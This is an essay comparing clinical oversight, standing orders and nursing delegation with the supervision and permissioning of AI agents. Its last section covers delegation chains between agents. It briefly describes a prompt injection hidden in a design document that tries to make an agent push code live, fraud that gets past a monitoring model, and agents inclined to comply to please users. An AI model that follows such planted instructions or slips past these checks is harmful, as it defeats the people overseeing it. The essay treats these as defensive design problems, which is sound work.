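One example is a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under a collaborative protocol, the physician might review every tenth prescription, every prescription for a child, or both. Under a supervisory protocol, the physician would review every prescription.

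In both protocols the overseeing physician must work at the practice that uses the product, specialise in the relevant field and be trained to oversee the product. A regulator, perhaps the state medical board, could revoke the protocol after complaints and could bar the physician from overseeing such products. The manufacturer would have to build in the switches and the monitoring tools, a duty that has no parallel in nursing.

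The FDA would choose the level. Morrell and colleagues suggest starting from an existing international scale of medical software risk. Products that treat non-serious conditions could operate independently, those for serious conditions would need at least a collaborative protocol, and those for critical conditions would always need a supervisory one. Better evidence would justify less oversight, and unrepresentative training data would justify more. Morrell and colleagues do not say how to weigh these considerations against one another.

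The AI supervision levels match the nursing rules less closely than they appear to. Florida's rule has the physician "maintain supervision for directing the specific course of medical treatment", which does not obviously require approving each prescription in advance. The supervisory protocol does require that approval, so it is stricter than the law it is based on. Independent operation is also narrower than full practice, since a nurse practitioner in Massachusetts may practise across a whole clinical category, while the AI product may perform only the functions on its list. Morrell and colleagues have in effect given the AI less authority than a nurse practitioner at both ends of the scale. That seems prudent, but it makes outcomes under the nursing regimes weak evidence about outcomes under theirs.

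### A scale of AI autonomy

Engineers usually describe the same choice as the machine's level of autonomy. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, adapts the scales used for self-driving cars and surgical robots to dental AI. At levels 0 and 1, the software is a passive tool or an aid to perception. Levels 2 and above can be compared with the protocols for medical AI.

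| When a person looks at the decision | Morrell and colleagues | Shujaat |
|---|---|---|
| Every time, before anything happens | Supervisory protocol | Level 2: the clinician approves or rejects a recommendation |
| Before starting and at irreversible steps, with monitoring in between | No separate level | Level 3: the AI carries out a task the clinician has started |
| At checkpoints, by sample or for chosen patients | Collaborative protocol | Level 4: the AI runs a whole workflow and escalates exceptions |
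| Afterwards, through the institution or regulator | Independent operation | Level 5: the AI works alone in a narrow setting |

Level 3 is the useful addition because it requires checkpoints before irreversible steps. A robot that helps to place a dental implant at this level follows a path the dentist has approved, and the dentist can interrupt it at any time. A physician could write the same checkpoints into a collaborative protocol, but Morrell and colleagues' scheme does not require them. An agent that books travel at Level 3 could search and compare freely but would have to stop before paying for a non-refundable ticket.

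Shujaat also assigns a level to each function rather than to the product. One dental system might read X-rays at level 2 and order aligners at level 4. The switches in a collaborative protocol serve a similar purpose, but Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA set one minimum level for the whole product. An agent that can do many unrelated jobs needs a separate level for each function.

The scales appear to disagree because they rate different risks. Shujaat rates the danger of having nobody watching, so level 5 is "very high" risk. Morrell and colleagues rate the danger of the condition being treated, and reserve independent operation for the lowest-risk products. A deployer needs both ratings, because an unsupervised agent with a trivial task may be safer than a closely supervised one with a dangerous task. Shujaat's scale is a conceptual proposal that nobody has yet tested in clinics,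 so it cannot show which level is safe for which job.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Every level except independence assumes, by analogy with licensing, that a supervisor can catch errors with reasonable effort. Evidence from people who work with AI advice casts doubt on whether supervisors can catch the errors.

In a study by Kücking and colleagues, 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound, with AI recommendations to help them (reported in Tajima, 2026, *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*). A correct recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and an incorrect one made the clinicians significantly less accurate. More experienced clinicians were less susceptible to bad advice. Making a decision with help differs somewhat from auditing an agent, but the result suggests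 that a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first does not provide an independent second opinion.

People also adjust their trust surprisingly little to a model's stated accuracy. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, members of the public predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, and were also shown a computer model's prediction. Their answers agreed with the model's about 75% of the time when they were told it was 60% accurate, and only 82% of the time when they were told it was 95% accurate.

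Tajima used these and similar results to build a simulation of nurses who work with AI advice. Its main equation is simple:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

Reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the AI's advice. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the nurse follows it 90% of the time, wrong advice leads to error in 9% of cases. In the simulation, reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the task's difficulty, and falls with the nurse's experience.

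For a novice with a highly complex task, Tajima calculates that the AI must be about 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%. At that accuracy, the novice prevents few of the AI's errors. The AI alone would be wrong in just under 11% of cases, and the novice, who follows it about 94% of the time, brings this down to just under 10%.

Overriding the AI can also cause errors, which Tajima's fuller model includes. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate, and a clinician who would be 80% accurate alone follows its advice 90% of the time. Following wrong advice produces errors in 4.5% of cases, and wrong overrides add another 2%. The total of 6.5% is worse than the AI's own error rate of 5% because the clinician in this example overrides good and bad advice equally often. Review helps only when reviewers override mainly the agent's mistakes, so a deployer should measure whether they do, not just how often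 they disagree with the agent.

These figures illustrate the mechanism but are poor estimates of its size. Tajima fitted the effect of AI accuracy to the speed-dating experiments but chose the values for experience and difficulty on theoretical grounds. Agreement with a model is also an imperfect measure of reliance, since people often agree with a correct answer they reached themselves. A trained physician checking a familiar drug may do much better. Still, Kücking and colleagues found an effect in the same direction among clinicians, and the simulation gives no reason to think that reviewers become more alert as errors become rarer.

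### How many hours review takes

Morrell and colleagues observe that a nurse practitioner treats one patient at a time, while software can treat many patients in many places at once. They count this as a benefit because it makes care easier to get, but it also multiplies the work of the physician who has to review the software's decisions.

Suppose the ear-infection product handles 5,000 cases a day and a physician needs three minutes to read each record and form an opinion. Suppose also that four in five patients are children, since ear infections are mostly a childhood illness.

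| Review rule | Cases reviewed a day | Physician hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription | 5,000 | 250 |
| Every child and every tenth adult | 4,100 | 205 |
| Every tenth prescription | 500 | 25 |
| Every hundredth prescription | 50 | 2.5 |

Full review would occupy 42 physicians, each reading for six hours per shift. That would still save 70% of the 833 hours they would need to see the patients themselves in ten-minute appointments. But the practice bought the product to save more than that, so review could shrink from three minutes per case to twenty seconds without anyone changing the protocol. The record would still show that a physician reviewed every prescription.

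The rule about children hardly reduces the load, though it sounds like a modest precaution. The writer of a collaborative protocol needs to know who the patients are before choosing which ones to single out.

*A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* (2026), an article about nurse staffing, argues that oversight needs someone with "the time and standing to exercise it", and that the number of staff is therefore a safety control. Similarly, an agent permission that requires human approval is incomplete unless it limits how many approvals one person may give in an hour.

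### Sampling and risk-based review

Supervisors could check a sample instead of reading everything, as banks and factories do. Morrell and colleagues build sampling into their collaborative protocol. In the example, reviewing every tenth prescription cuts review time from 250 hours to 25.

But random sampling reduces the number of errors caught in the same proportion. If the product is 99% accurate, 50 prescriptions a day are wrong. With Tajima's values for an experienced clinician and a moderately complex task, the reviewer would catch about 28% of the errors they see. Full review would catch 14 a day, and a one-in-ten sample would catch one or two. Either way, physicians would spend about 18 hours on review for each error they catch. The sample would also leave 45 wrong prescriptions a day that no physician looks at.

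Sampling is much better at measuring the agent's performance than at protecting individual patients. If a software update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, the daily sample would contain about 25 errors instead of five, and even an inattentive reviewer would probably notice within a few days. Rare failures take longer to find. If the product overlooked allergies recorded only in a scanned letter, and this affected one patient in a thousand, 25 patients would have received a drug they should not have after five days. The sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them, but a reviewer who catches 28% of the errors they see would have only about a 50% chance of having recognised the problem.

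Risk-based review saves more of the physician's time. Morrell and colleagues give the example of a physician who lets a product treat basic hypertension alone but becomes more involved if the patient has recently had a heart attack. Suppose a similar rule for ear infections could identify the 5% of cases that contain half of the errors. Reviewing those 250 cases would take 12.5 hours and catch about seven errors, or one every 1.8 hours. With so few cases, the physician could spend ten minutes on each and would probably catch more errors.

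Reviewing only flagged cases works only if the flagging rule finds the right ones. Facts independent of the agent, such as the patient's age, other medicines and recent hospital stays, are a safer basis for flagging than the agent's own confidence, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not flag the case. Reviewers still need to check a small random sample of the unflagged cases, since that is the only way to discover that the rule has been missing something.

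A deployer can also test reviewers' alertness directly by planting known errors among an agent's decisions. Airport X-ray machines do this to screeners by occasionally inserting the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. For part of the sample, the reviewer could decide on a treatment before seeing what the agent chose. That takes longer than approving the agent's answer, but it restores the independent judgement that the study of wound assessments found to be vulnerable.

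The timing of review matters as much as the number of cases reviewed. A physician who finds a wrong antibiotic the next morning can telephone the family and change it, but an agent that has sent a confidential file to a stranger cannot take it back. Reviewing a sample afterwards suits acts that are easy to reverse, and supervisors can use the hours this saves to approve irreversible acts in advance.

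## Standing orders and other permission given in advance

Approving each routine act separately takes a lot of a supervisor's time, so a supervisor can instead approve a whole class of cases in advance. A standing order is a signed, written instruction to perform a stated act for anyone who meets stated criteria. Under one standing order, a nurse at a flu clinic can vaccinate a hundred people in a day, and the physician who signed it may never meet any of them.

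### How standing orders differ from other instructions

A physician who writes an order for one patient has decided that this person should have this treatment. Under a standing order, a nurse or pharmacist decides whether the patient meets criteria the physician set earlier. The paperwork can still look much the same. The Washington State Department of Health (2025) says its standing order for COVID-19 vaccines works like an individual prescription in the recipient's name, with the State Health Officer as the prescriber.

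A guideline describes good treatment but doesn't authorize anyone to provide it. A nurse who has read that every adult should have a flu vaccine still needs an order, or independent authority, to vaccinate a patient.

A collaborative practice agreement leaves more decisions to the pharmacist. In Washington, the agreement sets the limits within which the pharmacist may prescribe, according to the state's Department of Health.

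| Instruction | Who decides that this patient should have the treatment | What the nurse or pharmacist decides |
|---|---|---|
| Order for one patient | The prescriber | How to carry it out |
| Standing order | The signer, for everyone who meets the criteria | Whether the patient meets them |
| Collaborative practice agreement | The pharmacist, within agreed limits | Which drug and dose to use, and when to change them |
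| Guideline | Somebody with separate authority | Nothing, on the strength of the guideline alone |

Hospitals use the terms "standing order", "protocol" and "order set" loosely, and *A-0457* (2013), the federal guidance for hospital inspectors, says that hospitals have no standard definition of a standing order. Inspectors look at who can start the treatment. A menu that a physician uses to build an order is not a standing order, because nothing happens until the physician chooses. But if the menu includes a protocol that lets a nurse replace a patient's potassium without asking first, that protocol is a standing order. The same test works for AI. Software that drafts a refund for a clerk to approve needs much less advance permission than software that pays it.

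### The parts of a standing order

Immunize.org's *Standing Orders for Administering Influenza Vaccine to Adults* (2025) is a template that any medical practice may adapt. Nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals may act under it only where state law allows, so it doesn't widen anyone's legal scope.

Every adult qualifies for the vaccine once a season. The template also has a rule for missing information, which is to vaccinate any patient who can't remember having this season's vaccine.

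The exclusions are either contraindications, which rule a vaccine out, or precautions, which are reasons for care. For example, someone who had a severe allergic reaction to an egg-based flu vaccine can't have another egg-based one, while a moderate or severe acute illness is a precaution. The nasal spray has a longer list of contraindications, including pregnancy and being 50 or older. The template also states that an egg allergy is no reason to withhold any flu vaccine, which matters because a nurse who remembered older advice might turn the patient away.

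The order specifies the act in detail. The usual dose is 0.5 millilitres, injected into the muscle of the upper arm, and a chart gives the needle length by sex and weight. Patients aged 65 or over should preferably have one of three vaccines designed to produce a stronger response, but the nurse may use another suitable vaccine if none of those is available. Without that fallback, a shortage would force the nurse to call a physician about every older patient.

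The nurse records the date, the manufacturer and lot number, the injection site, and who gave the vaccine. If the patient doesn't get the vaccine, the nurse records why. Those reasons can later show that the criteria exclude too many people.

Some cases go to someone with more expertise. If a patient once reacted severely to a flu vaccine and nobody knows which one, the template recommends consulting an allergist. The clinic must also have a written emergency protocol and the medicines to treat a reaction. Oregon Health Authority's *State of Oregon Statewide Standing Order* for the 2026–27 COVID-19 vaccine is simpler and says patients with any contraindication or precaution should see a clinician for further evaluation.

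The template ends with blanks for the name of the practice, the medical director's signature, a start date and an end date. The medical director can rescind the order early.

Montana DPHHS's *Montana Statewide Standing Order for Naloxone Opioid Antagonist* (2026) is a much shorter order for a different drug, naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Douglas Harrington, the State Medical Officer, signed it on 29 December 2025, and it runs for the calendar year 2026. Nine groups qualify, including the friends and relatives of anyone at risk of an overdose. A pharmacist may dispense two or more nasal sprays and must give basic instructions. The order lists no exclusions, and the only escalation is to call 911. Drafters can leave out exclusions when a mistaken act is nearly harmless. Naloxone does very little to someone who has taken no opioids, while a delay can kill someone who has.

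### Expiry and withdrawal

Most statewide naloxone orders and protocols have an expiry date, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Characteristics of Statewide Naloxone Distribution Mechanisms* (2024). The Louisiana Administrative Code limits each naloxone standing order to one year. An expiry date makes somebody review the order, but it can also interrupt the supply of a useful drug. When Wisconsin replaced its naloxone order in August 2025, pharmacists at pharmacies that did not re-enrol could no longer dispense naloxone without a prescription. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services also ended annual re-enrolment to make dispensing easier.

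States can withdraw a standing order when circumstances change. On 8 October 2025, North Carolina's health department gave five days' notice that it would rescind its standing orders for COVID-19 vaccines (NCDHHS, 2025). New federal recommendations had made the orders largely unnecessary, because people aged seven or over could now get the vaccine at a pharmacy without a prescription.

### The federal rule for hospitals

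Hospitals have to meet federal conditions to take part in Medicare. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), they may use standing orders only if:

1. the medical staff and the leaders of nursing and pharmacy have reviewed and approved them;
2. they are consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines;
3. the same groups review them regularly to check that they are still useful and safe;
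4. the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, promptly dates, times and signs each order in the patient's record.

Under *A-0457*, a yearly review of a standing order is enough if the hospital can also update the order when the guidelines change. Reviewers should consider whether the order has led to preventable harm and whether staff have followed it. Each order needs specific criteria for starting treatment, and it may not require nurses to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. The federal rule doesn't require such criteria for residents, who are physicians in training, so the criteria take the place of a judgement that the nurse has no authority to make.

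Under the fourth condition, a practitioner reviews each use of the order afterwards and may refuse to sign if the treatment was unnecessary. A refusal can't undo a dose already given, but repeated refusals would be good evidence that the criteria are too broad. Flu and pneumococcal vaccines are exempt from this step. Hospitals may not use standing orders at all to restrain or seclude a patient.

Even when the criteria are met, the treatment must be medically appropriate for the particular patient. The American Medical Association's *Regulatory myths standing orders* warns that Medicare likewise pays only if each service is tied to an authorised treating clinician and is necessary for the individual patient.

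### Statewide protocols

A statewide protocol applies to every pharmacist in the state who meets its conditions, so individual pharmacists don't have to find a prescriber willing to sign. The Network for Public Health Law found such protocols for naloxone in nine states. Four states had both a protocol and a statewide standing order, and Tennessee used a statewide collaborative agreement that worked like a standing order. In Virginia, people who dispense naloxone under the Department of Health's *Statewide Standing Order for Naloxone and Other Opioid Reversal Agents* (2026) must also follow protocols from the state's pharmacy board.

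An official needs legal power to sign a statewide order. A Montana statute gives the State Medical Officer that power for naloxone. In 2026, Oregon gave its Public Health Officer a similar power over vaccines and other preventive services, through a law the state describes as a response to changes in federal vaccine policy. A signer can grant less than the law allows. Thirty states and the District of Columbia let only pharmacies distribute naloxone under their orders or protocols, although in many cases the legislation would have allowed community organisations to distribute it too.

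A single signed standing order can cover many people. Missouri DHSS's *Missouri's naloxone standing order continues to save lives* reports 11,436 Medicaid claims under the state's order in 2025. A drafting error in such an order would affect patients at every pharmacy that used it.

### Standing orders against reminders

Dexter, Perkins and colleagues (2004), in *Inpatient computer-based standing orders vs physician reminders*, tested whether standing orders lead to more vaccinations than reminding physicians. Their randomised trial covered 3,777 general medicine patients at an urban public teaching hospital over 14 months from November 1998. In both groups, the hospital's computer identified patients who were due for a flu or pneumococcal vaccine. In one group it reminded the physician, who had to place the order, while in the other it sent an order straight to a nurse when the patient was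 about to go home.

| Vaccine | Eligible patients vaccinated after reminders | Eligible patients vaccinated under standing orders |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 30% | 42% |
| Pneumococcal | 31% | 51% |

The same software chose the patients in both groups, so better selection can't explain the difference. Most of it probably came from removing the physician's step, though the timing differed too. Although there were 3,777 patients, a later review, *Effectiveness of educational interventions for healthcare workers on vaccination dialogue*, lists only four teams in each group, so the habits of a few physicians or nurses could have affected the result.

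According to eWeek's *Standing Orders Put Flu Shots on Radar*, before carrying out the computer's orders, the nurses always asked whether the patient wanted the vaccine, had already had it or might be allergic to it. After a correction for patients who said they had already had the flu vaccine, the vaccination rates rose to 52% under standing orders and 36% after reminders. If the correction left those patients out, roughly one in five of the people the computer had flagged for a nurse didn't need the vaccine. The hospital's records for them were wrong or incomplete, and the nurses caught the errors by asking.

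The trial measured how many patients got a vaccine, not how many got the right one. *Lessons learned from implementation of an electronic decision support tool* (Malhotra, Martin-Blais et al., 2024) describes a hospital that began assessing patients for pneumococcal vaccination on admission. Vaccination rates rose, but fewer than half of the patients studied received the correct vaccine. Making an act easier leads people to do it more often, both correctly and incorrectly.

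The Community Guide's *Vaccination Programs* lists staff reluctance to vaccinate without a physician's order among the obstacles to standing orders. Because of that reluctance, some patients miss a useful vaccine, but it also limits the damage from a badly written order. An AI agent may instead apply a bad rule to every case that fits it.

### Blood pressure in barbershops

Unlike vaccination, treatment for high blood pressure needs repeated adjustment, so a collaborative practice agreement suits it better. *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 319 Black men in Los Angeles County whose systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading, was at least 140. The trial randomised the 52 barbershops rather than the men. Barbers in 28 shops encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist in the shop, while barbers in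 the other 24 encouraged healthier habits and a visit to the doctor.

Two pharmacists with special training in hypertension treated the men under agreements with the men's doctors. The protocol called for starting with two drugs, preferably amlodipine and a drug from one of two other classes, and adding a third if needed, preferably indapamide. The pharmacists could substitute a drug from another class for medical reasons. They tested the men's blood after each change of medicine and sent the doctor a note after each meeting.

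After six months, average systolic pressure had fallen by 27.0 points (to 125.8) in the pharmacists' group and by 9.3 points (to 145.4) in the other group. The adjusted difference was 21.6 points (95% confidence interval, 14.7 to 28.4). Nearly 64% of the men who saw a pharmacist got below 130/80, compared with about 12% of the others. *A qualitative analysis of post-hoc interviews with multilevel participants* reports that the improvement lasted to 12 months. Three men in the pharmacists' group developed acute kidney injury while taking indapamide, and all three recovered when they stopped taking it.

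This is strong evidence for the whole programme, but weaker evidence for the agreement itself. The men saw a pharmacist seven times on average, at a place they already visited every couple of weeks, and received $25 a visit towards their costs. Physicians specialising in hypertension regularly reviewed each man's treatment. The pharmacists also aimed for a lower blood pressure than the other men's doctors probably did. But an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, in which barbers only checked blood pressure and urged men to see a doctor, produced a difference of just 2.5 points. Doctors in that trial rarely increased the men's medication.

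Finding signers was hard even in a well-funded trial. About 40% of the men had no doctor to sign the agreement, so one community physician supervised their treatment.

### A standing order for refunds

Suppose that an online kitchenware shop wants an AI agent to issue refunds. The shop receives about 200 reports of broken goods a day, and the average refund is $30. Each part of the flu vaccine order has a counterpart in the agent's policy:

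| Part | Flu vaccine order | Refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Eligible nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals | One named agent, running the model version that the shop tested |
| Who qualifies | Every adult, once a season | A customer who reports within 30 days of delivery, with a photo, that an item costing up to $80 arrived broken |
| Who is excluded | Patients with a contraindication, such as a severe reaction to the same type of vaccine | Buyers of gift cards or final-sale items, customers with two refunds in the past 90 days, and anyone already disputing the payment with their bank |
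| The exact act | Inject 0.5 millilitres into the upper arm | Refund the item's price once, to the card that paid for it |
| The record | Date, lot number, site and vaccinator, or the reason for not vaccinating | Order number, amount, photo and policy version, or the reason for not paying |
| Escalation | Consult an allergist if nobody knows which vaccine caused a reaction | Pass the case to a clerk if a fact is missing or an exclusion applies |
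| Signature | Medical director | Head of customer service, who already has authority to approve such refunds |
| Expiry | The date on the form, or earlier withdrawal | After 90 days, on withdrawal, or when the model changes |

The shop should also set a daily limit on refunds, because an agent works much faster than a nurse. Ordinary refunds come to about $6,000 a day, so a limit of $9,000 would allow for busy days. Once the agent reaches the limit, clerks handle the remaining cases.

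Several of these limits work better for software than for people. The payment service can enforce the $80 maximum, the original-card requirement, the daily total and the expiry date even if a customer's message tricks the agent. Permission is also easier to withdraw. Wisconsin's pharmacists had to check the date on their copy of the naloxone order to see whether it was current, but the shop can stop every copy of the agent by switching off one permission.

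Having a named signer also helps because the head of customer service can work out before signing that the policy can cost at most $9,000 a day, and everyone knows whom to ask when it produces a strange result. Utah has taken a similar approach to medical AI. Its prescribing trials have a list of permitted drugs, and it has a draft category for AI that acts under a written protocol.

### Cases that fit the criteria but are wrong

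A man at a flu clinic meets every criterion but seems to think he is there for a blood test. The nurse would stop and find out what was going on, although the template doesn't mention confusion. The federal requirement that treatment suit the individual patient depends on someone noticing things like this.

Suppose a customer reports that her $75 pressure cooker arrived with a cracked lid, which flew off and burned her. The refund is within the policy, so the agent pays it and closes the case. A sensible clerk would also pay it, but would then tell a manager to stop selling the cooker.

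The shop can add injuries to the list of reasons to escalate, but the next odd case will be something else, perhaps a broken vase that arrived wrapped in another customer's invoice. An agent built on a capable language model might well flag both cases without a specific rule, which older refund software could not have done. However, an agent told to pay whenever the criteria are met may also record the burn accurately and do nothing about it. The policy should therefore tell the agent to escalate anything a clerk would want to mention to a manager, even though that wording is vague. The shop can plant a few such cases to see how often the agent escalates them.

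False information is a harder problem for refunds than for vaccines. People have little reason to lie to get a flu vaccine, and a Montana pharmacist can take a customer's word about a friend at risk because an unneeded naloxone spray does no harm. The nurses in the hospital trial corrected bad records by asking patients, who had no reason to mislead them. But a dishonest customer can get money by lying, so the shop's agent can't rely on asking whether the vase is really broken.

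### Whether software can check the facts

The shop can check much of a claim against records that the customer doesn't control, including the price, the delivery date and earlier refunds. Under Oregon's vaccine order, the vaccinator similarly looks up the patient's history in the state's immunisation registry. Software can do these checks faster than a clerk, without skipping any. It can also compare thousands of claims at once, which could reveal, for example, that nine accounts opened in the same week all reported the same broken vase.

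None of those records shows whether this vase is broken. The only evidence is the customer's description and the photo, and anyone can now make a convincing picture of a broken vase with an image generator. Software can recognise a reused photo, but a newly generated one is much harder to detect. Asking for the vase back would settle the question, but it would add postage and a delay for honest customers.

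A second AI model could read each case and flag anything unusual. Suppose that 2% of the 200 daily claims are false or need a person for some other reason, and that this model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Clerks would then read about 13 cases a day, and about three would be real problems. Over the policy's 90 days, the model would miss about 72 cases, which would cost around $2,160 at the average refund. Most shops would accept that loss, but a hospital could not accept the same number of missed allergies.

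The calculation assumes that the misses are random, but fraud isn't random. Someone who finds a kind of photo that gets past the second model will use it again from other accounts. Since ordinary refunds take up $6,000 of the $9,000 daily limit, a fraudster with enough accounts could take another $3,000 a day before the agent stopped, or $270,000 over 90 days. A weekly review of the totals would cut the loss to about $21,000, so the yearly review that satisfies the hospital rule would be far too slow.

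The barbershop pharmacists also measured what happened after each change of medicine, so they didn't have to rely on having chosen correctly. The shop could copy this safeguard by asking a random one in twenty customers to send back the broken item with a prepaid label, which would mean ten parcels a day. If 2% of claims were false, about one of these customers every five days would have no broken item to return, and at 10% it would be about one a day. Some honest customers will have thrown the pieces away, so the shop would need to ask for them before paying.

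## Passing a task on in nursing and in chains of AI agents

A standing order lets a nurse treat many patients whom the signer never meets. Nurses also hand single tasks to assistants, and each time they have to decide whether this assistant can safely do this task for this patient. ANA and NCSBN's *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019) set out a method for nurses in any state whose practice act leaves the matter open. (ANA is the American Nurses Association, a professional body.)

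The guidelines distinguish delegation from assignment. Helping a patient wash is part of an assistant's routine work, so it counts as an assignment. Delegation means handing over a task beyond the assistant's usual role, after the assistant has had extra training and shown they can do it.

### The five rights of delegation

Suppose a nurse wants an assistant to check a patient's blood sugar with a finger-prick meter, in a hospital where assistants learn this only through extra training. The nurse goes through five "rights", which NCSBN first published in the 1990s:

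1. **Right task.** The task is in the assistant's job description or the employer's written policies, which also set its limits.
2. **Right circumstance.** The patient's condition is stable. If it changes, the assistant tells the nurse, who decides whether the delegation is still appropriate.
3. **Right person.** The assistant has the skills and knowledge for the task. The nurse, the employer and the assistant all have to make sure of this.
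4. **Right directions and communication.** The nurse gives instructions specific to this patient, including what to record and when to report it. The assistant asks about anything unclear, agrees to do the task, and may not change how it is done without consulting the nurse.
5. **Right supervision and evaluation.** The nurse monitors the work, stays ready to step in, and checks the result afterwards.

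The finger-prick test might meet all five conditions in the morning and fail the second by lunchtime because the patient has become drowsy and confused. A permission for an AI agent can easily specify the task and the agent. Making the permission depend on stable circumstances is harder, because somebody has to notice when they change.

### What a nurse may not hand over

Under the guidelines, nurses may not delegate clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decisions. State rules are more specific. The Montana Board of Nursing's *General Nursing Functions and Tasks That May Not Be Delegated* lists five tasks: assessing the patient, making the nursing diagnosis, setting the goal of care, writing the care plan, and evaluating progress towards the goal. Colorado's statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Delegation of nursing tasks*, lets nurses delegate any task within their scope of practice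 that does not require a nurse's judgement. But a registered nurse may not delegate the choice of medicines to anyone without independent legal authority to choose them.

An assistant may therefore read the number on the meter, but the nurse decides what it means for this patient. Some tasks need judgement only for certain patients. Helping someone eat is routine for most patients but risky for one who has just had a stroke and may choke. So guidance from the State of Oklahoma requires the nurse to assess each patient before delegating and to determine that the assistant is competent in that patient's situation.

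### Why an assistant may not pass the task on

An assistant who has accepted a task may not delegate it to anyone else. If they cannot finish it or need help, they must tell the nurse immediately, and only the nurse may reassign the task. The nurse can take it back at any time.

ANA and NCSBN explain that only a licensed nurse can delegate, because the nurse is responsible and so must give the directions and decide who carries them out. Suppose the assistant asks a colleague to do the finger-prick test. The assistant knows how to use the meter, but may not know how to judge whether the colleague does. The colleague has not heard the nurse's instructions about this patient, such as which hand to avoid. If the result looks odd, the nurse will ask the assistant about it, who did not do the test.

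The guidelines divide the duties as follows:

| Who | Duties | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, through a nurse leader | Decide which tasks nurses may delegate and to whom, train and test assistants, review incidents | A safe system of delegation |
| Nurse | Decide whether to delegate for this patient, give instructions, stay available, follow up | The patient's overall care |
| Assistant | Refuse tasks they are not competent to do, keep their skills current, report problems, keep records | Doing the task correctly |

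These responsibilities overlap. The assistant is fully responsible for doing the test correctly, but the nurse remains just as accountable for the patient. The assistant's duty to refuse is also an independent check on the nurse's decision, and it applies even to a trained assistant who has not done the procedure often enough to do it safely.

### Whether a nurse can delegate to an AI system

The guidelines define the recipient of a task as a nurse or member of the assistive personnel who is competent to perform it and "verbally accepts the responsibility". A chatbot can produce the words "I accept", but it has no job to lose and no board can discipline it. Colorado's statute likewise refers to assistive "personnel". Even adding a group of human recipients can require legislation. According to the Nevada State Board of Nursing (2026), a bill passed in 2025 allowed Nevada's registered nurses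 to delegate to medical assistants.

Galatzan, Johnson and colleagues, in *Regulating at the AI frontier*, reviewed state legislation on AI and nursing up to 31 March 2025. They found that many practice acts do not cover decisions that nurses share with software, and argue that accountability must stay with the human practitioner. Five states had bills to protect nurses' scope or autonomy from AI, but none had enacted one. Minnesota's bill would have stopped hospitals from using AI in place of licensed professionals' expertise in ways that limit a nurse's independent judgement.

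Professional bodies take a similar position. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that an ANA think tank in April 2026 adopted the principle that AI must support nursing judgement without replacing it, and that nurses remain the final accountable decision-makers. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also supports AI that assists nurses' clinical judgement and opposes AI that replaces it.

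The College of Registered Nurses of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that AI "may assist but does not decide" and that nurses should keep a robot in sight or otherwise supervise it effectively. In a sample patient record, a robotic device helps move a patient, and the nurse then checks the patient's position and skin. The college accepts that AI may take over more routine tasks once it has proved safe and is trusted.

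For now, a nurse who uses AI is using a tool and still has the task. The five rights can still serve as a checklist, and *Empowering Faculty to Incorporate Large Language Models in Nursing* proposes teaching students to apply them when using language models. But the checklist offers less protection when the recipient is software. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI agent may be unlikely to challenge or reject a request, because its training favours following instructions and pleasing the user. Software also cannot take on the assistant's share of responsibility. Unless the law gives that share to the developer or deployer, the nurse bears it as well as their own. Galatzan and colleagues point out that nurses may then have to answer for outputs they did not design, do not fully understand and have no authority to override.

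### How agents pass work to other agents

AI agents already pass tasks to one another, much as a nurse passes tasks to assistants. In June 2026, Ibrahim and Li of Huawei published an authorization framework for chains of agents in *Overlaying Governance*. In one of their examples, Alice, a software developer, delegates a project to an agent called Planner. Planner has a second agent, DocReader, read the design document and a third, Copilot, change the code.

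The basic safeguard is to narrow authority at each step. An agent that delegates part of a task grants only the permissions that part needs, so DocReader can read documents but cannot access the code. Tomašev and colleagues would add *meta-permissions*, which determine what an agent may grant to others. Their reasoning, which is close to the nursing rule, is that an agent may be able to do a task without knowing enough to judge whether another agent can. They suggest that a third party approve the transfer in that case.

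Ibrahim and Li describe six types of delegation:

- **Full:** the agent may do whatever the person delegating may do.
- **Scoped:** the agent receives only some of those actions or resources, such as proposals but not budgets.
- **Conditional:** the permission works only in stated conditions, such as inside the company's network.
- **Temporal:** the permission starts or expires at a set time.
- **Depth-bounded:** the agent may pass the task on for at most *K* further steps. If *K* is 0, it may not pass it on at all.
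- **Group:** several people have to approve, for example two out of three managers.

A designer can combine most of these. In the framework's terms, a nursing assistant's authority is scoped and conditional on the patient remaining stable, and it has a *K* of 0.

When an agent tries to open a file, the authorization software looks for three things:

1. a human who has permission to open that file;
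2. an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that human to the agent;
3. an active session that places the agent in the part of the organisation to which the file belongs.

If any of them is missing, the software refuses. An agent can never grant itself authority, and cancelling one link ends the authority of every agent that depends on it.

Suppose the design document contains a hidden instruction to push the project's code to the live website. DocReader may try to follow the instruction, but it has no permission to use the code repository, so the attempt fails. Copilot could still push the code if the instruction reached it through Planner. The safeguard also works only if every attempt goes through the authorization software.

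Ibrahim and Li prove that any agent their system authorises meets the three conditions. This rules out authority that does not come from a human, but it does not show that each agent has less authority than the one above it. Alice may both read the documents and change the code, and DocReader is in her chain, so the policy's designer has to limit DocReader to reading, for instance by putting the documents and the code in separate scopes. Ibrahim and Li leave the designer to define what counts as a narrower scope, since the rules for this differ between fields.

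The checks are fast. In the largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, adding agents raised the median time for a check from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled, because a few checks were much slower. The test chains went at most two steps beyond the first agent, so the results provide little evidence about long chains.

### Three sub-agents and a $500 limit

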